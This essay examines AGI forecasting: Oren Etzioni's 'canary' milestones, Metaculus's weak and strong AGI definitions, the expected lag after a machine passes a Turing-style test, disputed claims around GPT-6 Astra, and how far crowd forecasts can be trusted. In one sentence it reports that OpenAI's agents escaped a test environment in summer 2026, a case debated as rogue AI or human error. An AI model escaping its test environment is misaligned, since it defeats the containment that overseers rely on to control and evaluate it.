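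Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Etzioni had pictured a canary that visibly collapses, but in this case even specialists with access to private data were unsure months later whether the threshold had been crossed.

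By his definition, AI has only partly met the condition for this canary. It now does much of the work between a researcher's idea and the result, but the evidence that it can choose worthwhile problems for itself is weak.

### What Etzioni has said since

In October 2020, eight months after his article, Etzioni told Stanford HAI that the canaries "haven't yet fallen". The conversation was mostly about GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. He compared the excitement about it to earlier enthusiasm for technologies such as expert systems, and said it could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old can. But he left open whether such models might be another route to intelligence, much as a Boeing 747 flies without resembling a bird.

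He also doubted that anyone would want to rely on GPT-3 for the SAT, the exam he would have used to begin a proper Turing test. Less than two and a half years later, in March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on the math section.

By the end of 2023, Etzioni's tone had changed. In GeekWire's *NY Times vs Microsoft plus Oren Etzioni on AI*, he said the biggest surprise was "the emergence of general tools". AI used to be narrow, he said, and people had to start from scratch for each new application. He credited the new systems with a "somewhat limited but very real intelligence" and thought nobody in the field had expected them to arrive so quickly.

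This is a significant concession, because the difficulty of carrying a success from one task to the next was a large part of his case that AGI was far off. In 2020 he had dismissed victories at Go because that kind of transfer took years of human work. By his own account, the obstacle had shrunk a great deal within four years. None of his canaries was designed to detect this change, though a single model that could write code, summarise a contract and discuss a film was a fundamental new capability.

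He has not become an alarmist. In early 2026, he complained in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes and the messy reality of the AI boom* that an AI agent could save him an hour and a half on one request and then produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. He rejected the idea that AI was a new digital species and called agents "power tools, but still tools". His complaint about reliability fits the record of self-driving cars and AI doctors, which do well on average but fail where a person would not.

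Etzioni has become more concerned about AI's present harms. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (2026), he agreed with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first. That October he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who considers advanced AI an existential threat. Etzioni wrote in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* (2026) that they disagreed about whether the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment that summer was due to rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves.

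He is still wary of laws made out of fear. Schlott quotes him in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* as saying, "I worry more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence."

### The order in which they are falling

Etzioni endorsed the remark that worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but only "until the canaries start dying". If the Winograd schemas count as part of his conversational canary, that canary had arguably died before he published. If only a substantive dialogue counts, it died when chatbots became fluent, around the time of his 2023 interview. On either reading, the time to start preparing came years before anyone could determine whether a machine had passed the silver test.

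Language models account for the canaries that have gone furthest. They solved the schemas and now hold conversations, interview patients and run experiments, so treating these as separate warnings exaggerates the evidence that AGI is near. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the chance of AGI within five years is 10 per cent and that each canary is twice as likely to fall if AGI is that close as if it is not. The fall of three independent canaries would raise the estimate to 47 per cent. If all three fell because of one advance, it would rise only to 18 per cent. The right figure is probably between the two, because each task also needed work of its own.

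Driving is the exception. Waymo built its service through many years of engineering devoted to one task, with detailed maps and chosen cities. Etzioni's complaint about AlphaGo, that people had done most of the work, also applies to Waymo. Even a self-driving car that fully met his condition might be weak evidence of how close AGI was.

*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested more hopefully that developers would have to solve limited versions of AI safety before anyone could deploy driverless cars or AI doctors. It treated whether those solutions would carry over to AGI as a separate debate. So far, developers have relied on restricting where the system operates and keeping people available to help. These precautions are sensible for a taxi but would be hard to apply to an AI whose value lay in working anywhere without supervision.

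Automated research is the only item on Etzioni's list that is clearly a canary in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense, because progress on it could speed up progress on the remaining canaries. It is also the hardest for outsiders to observe. Anyone can ride in a driverless taxi, but a few companies hold the best evidence on automated research and decide how much of it to release.

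## What counts as AGI in these forecasts?

Metaculus has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive, an easier one and a stricter one. The lag question opened after one and before the other, and it probably uses the easier definition. If so, passing the silver test is one of the requirements for AGI, and the lag measures the time from passing it to meeting any requirements that remain.

### The easier question: weakly general AI

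Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on 18 January 2020. About 1,700 people have answered it. It concerns a single AI system that meets four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

- It can "reliably pass" a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal.
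- It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande.
- It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 this meant a score of 600 out of 800.
- It learns to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. It may use only the picture on the screen and the standard controls.

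Two of these criteria also limit how much the system may practise. Fewer than ten SAT exams may appear in its training data, although it may train on any number of other mathematics problems. It is also limited to 100 hours of *Montezuma's Revenge*, far less than earlier programs that explored the whole game had played. The game gives players few points as they search for keys and avoid traps, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance.

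The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. This excludes a bundle of separate programs, each built for one criterion. The forum comment *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* describes a way around the rule. Someone could take a language model such as GPT-5 and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The resulting single network could discuss all three tasks but might be no better, and perhaps worse, at anything else. This objection seems right, because the rule allows a single system trained specifically for these tests.

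Metaculus can settle the question if somebody demonstrates such a system, or if its developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is when the public first learns of the system and its capabilities, which may be well after a laboratory builds it.

### The stricter question

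Metaculus opened the stricter question on 23 August 2020. Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, reproduces the question's criteria in its market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. The criteria are tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, rather than ones that are easy for a typical graduate.

The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The system also needs general robotic abilities. Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or do something equivalent.

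The other two criteria are benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. One, MMLU, is a collection of questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on many academic and professional subjects. The system must average 90 per cent and score at least 75 per cent in every subject. The other, APPS, consists of programming problems. The system must solve 90 per cent of those at job-interview level on its first attempt.

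Even these criteria may be too weak. The creator of the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself might still qualify. Traders put the chance that the criteria would prove too weak at 76 per cent, but the market had only seven traders, and its creator will decide the outcome by personal judgement.

### Which definition does the lag question use?

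The lag question's title refers to "an AGI system". The question opened on 7 May 2020, fifteen weeks before the stricter question, so it can't originally have relied on the stricter question's criteria for AGI.

The easier question had been open since January under a different name. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, applies the same four criteria to "an artificial general intelligence". Metaculus had replaced this term with "weakly general AI" by March 2023, as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) shows. A forecaster who looked for Metaculus's definition of an "AGI system" in May 2020 would therefore have found one that included the silver test by name.

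Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) offers some further support. It is about the interval between weak AGI and a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, and it opened two days before the lag question. The two may belong to a set of interval questions that all use the easier definition.

None of this is conclusive. The early copy also mentions a question about whether machines had reached parity with humans in a particular adversarial test, and the lag question could have used that. The lag question's title still says "AGI", while the titles of the other two questions now specify a weak form. This could be an oversight or a deliberate difference. The easier definition is the most likely, but only the lag question's resolution criteria could confirm it.

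### When the test is part of the definition

Suppose the lag question does use the easier definition. Let *T* be the date when a machine first passes the silver test, and let *W*, *S* and *M* be the dates when machines first meet the Winograd, SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge* criteria. AGI arrives on date *A*, when one system can do all four, so

*A* ≥ max(*T*, *W*, *S*, *M*).

*A* can't be earlier than *T*, so the lag, *A* − *T*, can't be negative. It is zero if the silver test is the last criterion to be met and the system that passes it also meets the other three.

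The table shows three cases with invented dates.

| | Game comes last | Silver test comes last | Silver test comes last, but the winner can't play the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winograd schemas** | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
| **SAT mathematics** | 2033 | 2033 | 2033 |
| ***Montezuma's Revenge*** | 2038 | 2034 | 2034 |
| **Silver test** | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |
| **One system meets all four** | 2038 | 2035 | 2037 |
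| **Lag** | 3 years | 0 years | 2 years |

The requirement to pass "reliably" could also create a lag. A program that won one silver-type contest by luck would mark the start of the lag, but the criterion for weakly general AI wouldn't be met until that program or a successor could pass consistently.

The recorded lag might still be negative because of how Metaculus settles the questions. Developers could announce a system that meets all four criteria before anyone had put it through a formal silver test. If Metaculus accepted the announcement as evidence of AGI but required a contest to settle the silver test question, AGI would have the earlier date even though the system could already pass the test.

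The possibility of a zero lag affects how to read a median. If a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance to a lag of exactly zero, only another 10 per cent has to come from lags between zero and the median. That is one-sixth of the 60 per cent given to non-zero lags. The forecaster could therefore give a median of about a year and still think that the lag, if it is not zero, will probably be much longer.

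*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* gives a reason to expect no lag. It argues that the silver test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one.

Under this definition, the lag might have little to do with preparing for AGI, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a warning. The three years in the first column of the table are only the time it takes a machine that can already converse and do mathematics to learn an old video game. Such a lag would not help settle the dispute between Etzioni and Kokotajlo.

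The lag would be more informative under the stricter definition. A machine that could pass a two-hour test of hostile questioning with images and audio could almost certainly pass a shorter text-only test, so a negative lag would still be very unlikely. But a zero lag would also be unlikely, because the machine would have to build the model car as well.

### Other definitions of AGI

Samotsvety's 2023 definition also counts AGI as achieved when a system passes a harder Turing test. The definition refers to a human in the top 5 per cent, meaning someone who answers a range of general and specialised questions better than 95 per cent of the population. Samotsvety asked their forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition instead of its exact wording. This avoids silly edge cases but makes the forecasts harder to check, because two forecasters might interpret the spirit differently.

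A reader commenting on Samotsvety's forecasts objected that an AI could pass the test and still have little economic effect, perhaps because regulations restricted it or it cost more than human workers. This is the opposite of Samotsvety's own objection. The reader would have preferred forecasts of economic growth or of AI's share of the inputs to the economy.

The prediction market *AGI When?* also equates AGI with passing a high-quality adversarial test, but it resolves to the year in which a system capable of passing exists, even if nobody runs the test that year. This makes it less likely that AGI will be recorded late, but someone has to judge whether an untested system could have passed.

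Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, has proposed a "Turing-AGI test" in which a judge still assesses the machine, but the machine doesn't have to pass as human. The judge designs several days of work for a machine or a skilled person to do on a computer with internet access. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls. The machine passes if it works as well as a skilled human. This test measures usefulness much more directly than the silver test does, and a machine wouldn't fail for knowing facts that most people don't.

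Other definitions don't involve a Turing test. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed several levels of AGI, based on how well a system performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. They classed ChatGPT and similar chatbots as "emerging" AGI, the lowest level. If that level counts as AGI, the lag is negative, because AGI arrived more than two years before systems passed conversational Turing tests in 2025. For the higher levels, the lag could still be long.

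*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and others, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. As summarised in Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released*, its method draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological account of the abilities that make up human intelligence, and averages a system's scores in ten equally weighted categories. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 58 per cent.

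The market requires a score above 95 per cent, so a system that was perfect in nine categories would need more than 50 per cent in the tenth. It could count as AGI despite one serious weakness, whereas the Metaculus question requires a system to meet every criterion. GPT-5's score is relevant to the lag because GPT-5 also fooled more than half of its judges in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. It could usually pass for human but was only a little over halfway to AGI on this measure.

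OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that this definition has two parts, breadth and autonomy. It doesn't require a machine to pass as a person, so machines could meet it while still being recognizable as machines in conversation, which would make the lag negative.

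### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

The choice of definition became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model. At a news conference on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But Business Standard reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived but gave neither a definition nor further evidence, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

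The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of generative AI, replied that announcing AGI without defining it confuses the debate. Expansión reports that he thought Astra still fell short of conventional definitions. He acknowledged progress in areas such as programming but saw no evidence of the general abilities AGI would need, and he didn't accept high benchmark scores as a substitute for that evidence.

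Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It places an AI in an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent. Astra scored 62.7 per cent when ARC Prize ran it on the foundation's standard setup.

The scores differ because the two setups retain different amounts of Astra's earlier work. The standard setup removes its internal reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The Provider Adapter setup preserves that reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the higher score seems at least as relevant to a comparison with people, because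 people remember what they have just tried.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. Leaving out the people who failed probably made this baseline harder to beat. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its memory preserved, beat the baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level. This result is strong evidence that Astra learns quickly in environments like those in the benchmark.

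ARC Prize nevertheless said the result was not proof of AGI, because its environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model ARC Prize had tested, which is consistent with that position.

OpenAI's own figures don't show that Astra meets the Charter's definition either. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with several steps. People wouldn't get everything right on such tests, but these scores are far from showing that Astra outperforms humans at most valuable work.

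Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) uses a lower standard, by which AGI already exists. It claims that Astra meets the definition of "competent AGI" that Forrester had published 13 months earlier, as does Anthropic's Claude Fable with suitable supporting software. Forrester deserves some credit for setting its standard in advance. But competent AGI is only the first of its four stages, and Forrester sells companies advice on how to plan for them.

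If AGI is dated from Astra's launch, the lag is about 18 months, counting from Jones and Bergen's first results in March 2025. Marcus would say the lag hasn't ended. He and those who date AGI from Astra's launch disagree about the definition of AGI at least as much as about what Astra can do.

### Which of Metaculus's criteria have machines met?

Metaculus's questions at least offer a checklist. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (March 2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that machines had met three of the four criteria for weakly general AI. Citing a post by Stefan Schubert, Mollick said that GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd schema criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion, leaving only the Atari game.

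This list is too generous, mainly because it names three different models while the question requires one. GPT-3 also scored only 78 per cent on WinoGrande in OpenAI's own tests, although models trained on that kind of problem have since passed 90. GPT-4 scored 700 on the SAT's mathematics section, well above 600, but outsiders can't check whether its training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on large parts of the internet could easily have seen more.

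| Criterion | Best evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | | |
| Silver-type Turing test | GPT-4.5 fooled 73% of judges in five minutes; GPT-5 fooled 59% in 15 | Arguably, but not with expert judges |
| Winograd schemas | Specially trained models have passed 90% | Yes |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 scored 700 | Score yes, training limit unknown |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Outstanding on Mollick's list in March 2026 | Not shown |
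| One unified system | Separate successes by different models | Not shown |
| **Stricter question** | | |
| Two-hour adversarial test | The longest passes came in 15-minute games | Not shown |
| Assembling a model car | Progress in controlling humanoid robots | Not shown |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | Laboratories have reported averages above 90% | Average yes, every subject unclear |
| Programming (APPS) | Models have improved greatly at other coding tasks | Unclear |

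The Atari game looks like the easiest gap to close. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current model can learn unfamiliar games with little practice, and the criterion limits the amount of play, not the time a model spends thinking between moves. But *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires precise timing, and success at one kind of game doesn't establish success at another. It is also unclear what "learn" means for a model that has probably read descriptions of all 24 rooms.

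For the stricter question, an older analysis by the Longterm Wiki found that models such as GPT-4o and o3 were closest to meeting the language and reasoning criteria and well behind in robotics and coding. Coding has since improved enough that a current model might well meet the APPS criterion, but laboratories now favour newer benchmarks.

Robotics is further behind. The personal website *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* put progress towards AGI at 98 per cent in July 2026, after Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a set of models that can control a humanoid robot's whole body, including its fingers. The release doesn't establish that the robot can build a detailed model car from written instructions, which would require handling small parts accurately through a long series of steps.

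Metaculus probably hasn't resolved even the easier question, on weakly general AI. In early November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's news tracker, *The Wire* (2026), was still linking new stories to that forecast.

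## How long a lag have forecasters given, and how far can the figures be trusted?

In October 2025, the median forecast among the 41 people who answered Metaculus's lag question was that AGI would follow the silver test by about 1.3 years. The lower and upper quartiles were 1.06 and 2.53 years in one saved copy of the forecast, and 1.07 and 2.84 years in another.

The median seems to move very little. In mid-November 2025, Metaculus showed 1.3 years and 41 forecasters, the same as in August. But between August and the end of October, the medians from Metaculus's much larger crowds moved by six months for weakly general AI and by almost a year for the stricter general AI.

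### An odd lower quartile

The quartiles are strangely spaced. If forecasters could enter any lag from zero upwards, a quarter of the probability would cover the first 13 months after the test, the next quarter only the following three months, and the third quarter the 15 to 18 months after that. There is no obvious reason why AGI should be especially likely to arrive between 13 and 16 months after a machine passes a conversational test.

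The numbers make more sense if the answer scale begins at one year. Then a quarter of the probability lies within about three weeks of the bottom of the scale, and the rest thins out steadily at longer lags. Many forecasters probably wanted to enter a very short lag and chose the lowest value allowed. This is an inference from the quartiles, and only the question's settings could confirm it. A scale that starts above zero would not be unusual, since Metaculus uses logarithmic scales for some quantities, and these can't include zero.

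The effect of the scale's lower limit on the median depends on whether forecasters could put probability below that limit. Some Metaculus questions allow this. The question about the Loebner silver medal, for example, showed 10.4 per cent of the probability on dates before the scale began. If the lag question works the same way, almost a quarter of the probability could lie below one year and the median would still be a genuine estimate. If it doesn't, anyone who expected a lag of a few months, or no lag at all, had to choose something just over a year, and the crowd's real median could be well under 1.3 years.

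The narrow range of the lag forecasts is another reason to be suspicious of them. Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. In October 2026, the median answer from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months. The upper quartile is almost 14 times the lower one, compared with less than three times for the lag question. Even if the lag is easier to predict than the time to superintelligence, it is unlikely to be that much easier. A scale that cut off the short answers would explain at least part of the difference.

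### The lag implied by Metaculus's two AGI dates

Far more people have forecast when AGI will arrive than have forecast the lag. About 1,800 have answered the question on weakly general AI, and about 1,900 have answered the stricter one on general AI. Subtracting one median from the other gives a lag based on more people's forecasts, but not necessarily a better-informed one.

But the result measures a different interval, from weakly general AI to the stricter form. Weakly general AI requires passing the silver test, so the lag from that test to the stricter form of AGI should be at least as long as this interval. If the lag question uses the easier definition, as seems likely, the two intervals don't overlap, because the lag ends when weakly general AI arrives and the other interval begins.

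The table shows how the implied interval has changed. The values for 2023 and about a year earlier come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and those for October 2022 come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The rounded values for March 2023 come from the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The later values come from Metaculus's own pages, including *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020).

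| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a year before The Decoder's article | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | About 15 years |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| March 2023 | A little over 2 years away | About 10 years away | About 8 years |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5.8 years |
| By February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | 4.8 years |
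| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 years |
| 20 October 2025 | May 2027 | October 2033 | 6.4 years |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 years |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

Over the long term, forecasters brought forward their dates for both the limited Turing test and general AI. They moved the date for general AI further, so the gap shrank from about 15 years to about three. The Decoder attributed the early part of this change to advances in language models.

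Small changes in the implied interval mean much less, and a change of less than a year is probably noise. On 20 October 2025 the two medians on Metaculus were 6.4 years apart. Ten days later, on the page for Anthony's question, the gap was 5.7 years, because the median for weakly general AI had moved five months later and the median for general AI had moved four months earlier. No development in those ten days obviously justified moving the two dates in opposite directions.

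The drop in the lag from July to October 2026 is a little larger, and this time both medians moved earlier, the one for weakly general AI by almost a year and the one for general AI by almost two. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during those months. The launch may well have caused the shift, though the dates alone don't prove it.

The dates have also been wrong. In mid-2023 the crowd gave even odds that someone would announce a weakly general AI by January 2026, and Metaculus had not recognised one by then. A good median should be too early about half the time, so one miss is weak evidence against the forecast. The revisions are more worrying. In early 2020 about 20 forecasters put weakly general AI in 2050, and the median later moved from 2042 to 2026 in about a year. A shift of almost 17 years in that time means the forecasters did not know much when they made the earlier estimate.

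Another implied interval starts from a hard Turing test. In October 2025, 175 forecasters gave a median of 10 May 2029 for the long, informed, adversarial test, about 4.4 years before the median for general AI that month. The criteria for general AI include a two-hour adversarial test with images and audio, so this interval mostly reflects how much longer forecasters expected the other criteria to take, probably robotics most of all.

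That May 2029 median is hard to reconcile with another forecast on the same page. The 525 people forecasting the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor gave an 85 per cent chance that a computer would pass the bet's two-hour test before 2030. For the long, informed, adversarial test, the quartiles imply a chance of perhaps 55 or 60 per cent by the same date. That test's requirement for expert judges and confederates could explain some of the gap, but its pass mark is also more lenient. The rest of the gap is probably because different people answered the two questions.

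### Why medians cannot simply be subtracted

Asking the same people both questions wouldn't make an implied lag reliable. The table shows why, using three equally likely worlds.

| | Silver test passed | AGI arrives | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 2026 | 2037 | 11 years |
| World B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| World C | 2036 | 2038 | 2 years |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2037** | **2 years** |

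The median dates are nine years apart, but the median lag is only two years. Subtracting one median date from the other gives the wrong lag because the test date, 2028, comes from world B and the AGI date, 2037, comes from world A, and no world has both dates.

The difference between the medians can also understate the median lag. For example, there might be three equally likely scenarios: the test is passed in 2026 and AGI follows in 2036, the test is passed in 2030 and AGI follows in 2031, or the test is passed in 2031 and AGI follows in 2041. The median dates are then 2030 and 2036, six years apart, but the median lag is ten years. Someone who knows only the two medians can't tell whether the difference between them is too high or too low, or by how much.

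Averages don't have this problem. In the table, the average test date is 2030, and both the gap between that and the average AGI date and the average lag are about 4.7 years. But forecasting sites report medians for good reason, since a few people who expect AGI in 2150 can move an average far into the future.

Metaculus's figures show how far direct and implied intervals can diverge. In October 2026, the direct forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28.1 months, or 2.3 years, while the implied interval from weakly general AI to general AI was 3.2 years. Together, these figures place superintelligence about ten months before an AI that meets the criteria for general AI. This order is conceivable, because the general AI would need robotic skills that a superintelligence might lack. More likely, the two methods give different answers, and differences between the groups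 of forecasters add to the discrepancy.

The mismatch was larger in the year before. At the end of October 2025, the direct forecast for superintelligence was 32.8 months and the implied interval to general AI was 5.7 years, which would have put superintelligence three years before general AI. Direct questions have tended to produce shorter intervals. An older copy of Metaculus gave 42.2 months from weak AGI to superintelligence and only 19.7 months to a superintelligent "oracle", when the implied interval to general AI was 4.8 years. The 1.3-year lag fits this pattern. Forecasters may think of rapid progress when asked to picture what follows a breakthrough, and of everything that could cause delay when asked for a date.

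### Starting the clock in March 2025

Subtraction does give the median lag when one of the two dates is known. If a machine has already passed the silver test, the median lag is the median AGI date minus the date of the pass.

The pass dates from March 2025 if Jones and Bergen's five-minute games count, and from May 2026 if only their peer-reviewed 15-minute games do. The table applies the direct forecast to both dates. It gives a range for the upper quartile because the two saved copies differ.

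| Date of the pass | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2027 to early 2028 |
| May 2026 | June 2027 | September 2027 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

If the March 2025 results count as a pass, the crowd's median lag ran out in July 2026, and Metaculus had not recognised AGI under either of its definitions by then. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the crowd considered a lag longer than the median as likely as a shorter one. Once the median had passed without AGI, half of the remaining probability lay before the forecast's original upper quartile, around the end of 2027. Someone who trusted the crowd and accepted the March 2025 pass should therefore have given AGI an even chance of arriving by then.

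Those who date AGI from the launch of GPT-6 Astra could call the 41 forecasters remarkably accurate, but neither Metaculus definition supports them yet.

Fixing the date of the pass also makes the larger crowds' forecasts usable. Subtracting that date from the October 2026 median forecasts for the two kinds of AGI gives the following lags, with quartiles in brackets.

| Date of the pass | Lag to weakly general AI | Lag to general AI |
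|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2.4 years (1.5 to 4.6) | 5.6 years (3.0 to 11.5) |
| May 2026 | 1.3 years (0.4 to 3.5) | 4.5 years (1.9 to 10.4) |

These are probably the best crowd estimates of the lag available. They come from more than forty times as many forecasters as the direct question had, and those forecasters could take the progress of 2025 and 2026 into account. Their ranges are also much wider, which seems right given how little anyone knows.

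One of the four medians matches the direct forecast of 1.3 years. This is weak support for the 41 forecasters, because having two start dates and two definitions made a match fairly likely. The definition affects the lag more than the start date does. Moving the date of the pass by 14 months changes the lag by just over a year, while switching from the easier definition to the stricter one adds more than three years.

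Even one of the larger forecasts, for weakly general AI, put at least a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Its lower quartile was 23 September 2026, but the saved copy dates from 26 October. Some forecasters may think that a suitable system already exists and that Metaculus hasn't recognised it. Others have probably not updated their predictions.

### Forecasts from outside Metaculus

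Other groups have given much longer timelines, though none forecast the lag itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 89 were experts, only some of whom specialised in AI.

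Forecasters in the tournament estimated when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test reliably, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours. Hadshar places this standard between Metaculus's easier and stricter definitions. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 per cent range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046.

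The forecast dates depended more on who was asked than on which definition was used. When the tournament ended in October 2022, Metaculus had medians of 2028 for its easier definition and 2040 for its stricter one. The superforecasters gave a date 20 years after the later of these, although differences in definition alone would have put it between them.

The tournament also gives a rough idea of how long AGI might take after a machine passes a hard Turing test. Participants estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance by 2050 and 74.8 per cent by 2100. Drawing a straight line between those points puts even odds at about 2077, about 17 years after their median for the system that passes the test. For the experts, the same method gives about 2056, ten years after their median. These intervals again come from subtracting medians,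 and they also assume that the probability rises in a straight line. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the Bostrom question. Still, both groups evidently expected a long gap between the test and AGI.

A survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something that changed the world as much. The median superforecaster gave this a 13 per cent chance by 2070. The superforecasters who took the survey had forecast that a system would pass the two-hour test in 2060, so they thought AGI by this definition would most likely still not exist ten years later.

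The same survey gives reason not to take any of these numbers too literally. The superforecasters gave a 3.8 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, but only a 3 per cent chance that it would do so by 2100. The experts gave 16 and 10 per cent. Both pairs of answers are inconsistent, because an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline. About 26 per cent of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38 per cent agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. Even these experienced forecasters changed their answers when the wording changed.

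Their forecasts are also old, as participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Discussion didn't always reduce disagreement. Over the tournament, the spread of estimates for the date of the test-passing system fell by 38 per cent among superforecasters but rose by 35 per cent among the AI specialists, who numbered only nine.

Samotsvety's forecast came three months later. It defines AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a very capable human, so its date can be read as the end of a lag that starts with an easier test. The years by which the eight forecasters gave AGI a 50 per cent chance averaged 2041 and ranged from 2034 to 2060. Counting from March 2025, the lag averages about 16 years and ranges from nine to 35. The forecasters also gave a 31 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, which would be a lag of under five years.

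Samotsvety had previously given AGI a 32 per cent chance of arriving by late 2042, and now gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by a slightly earlier date. They attributed the change to having spent more time thinking and having tried the latest systems. They noted that their good record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months.

### How good are crowds at forecasting AI milestones?

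AGI has not arrived under Metaculus's definitions, so nobody can check a crowd's record of forecasting it. The nearest substitute is the crowd's record on smaller AI questions. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

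A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* claimed that Metaculus's AGI forecasts were no more reliable than chance. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied with the community's average scores on resolved questions, where lower is better. A year before resolution, the community scored 0.145 across all subjects but 0.254 on AI, slightly worse than if it had answered 50 per cent every time. Six months before resolution, its AI score was 0.240.

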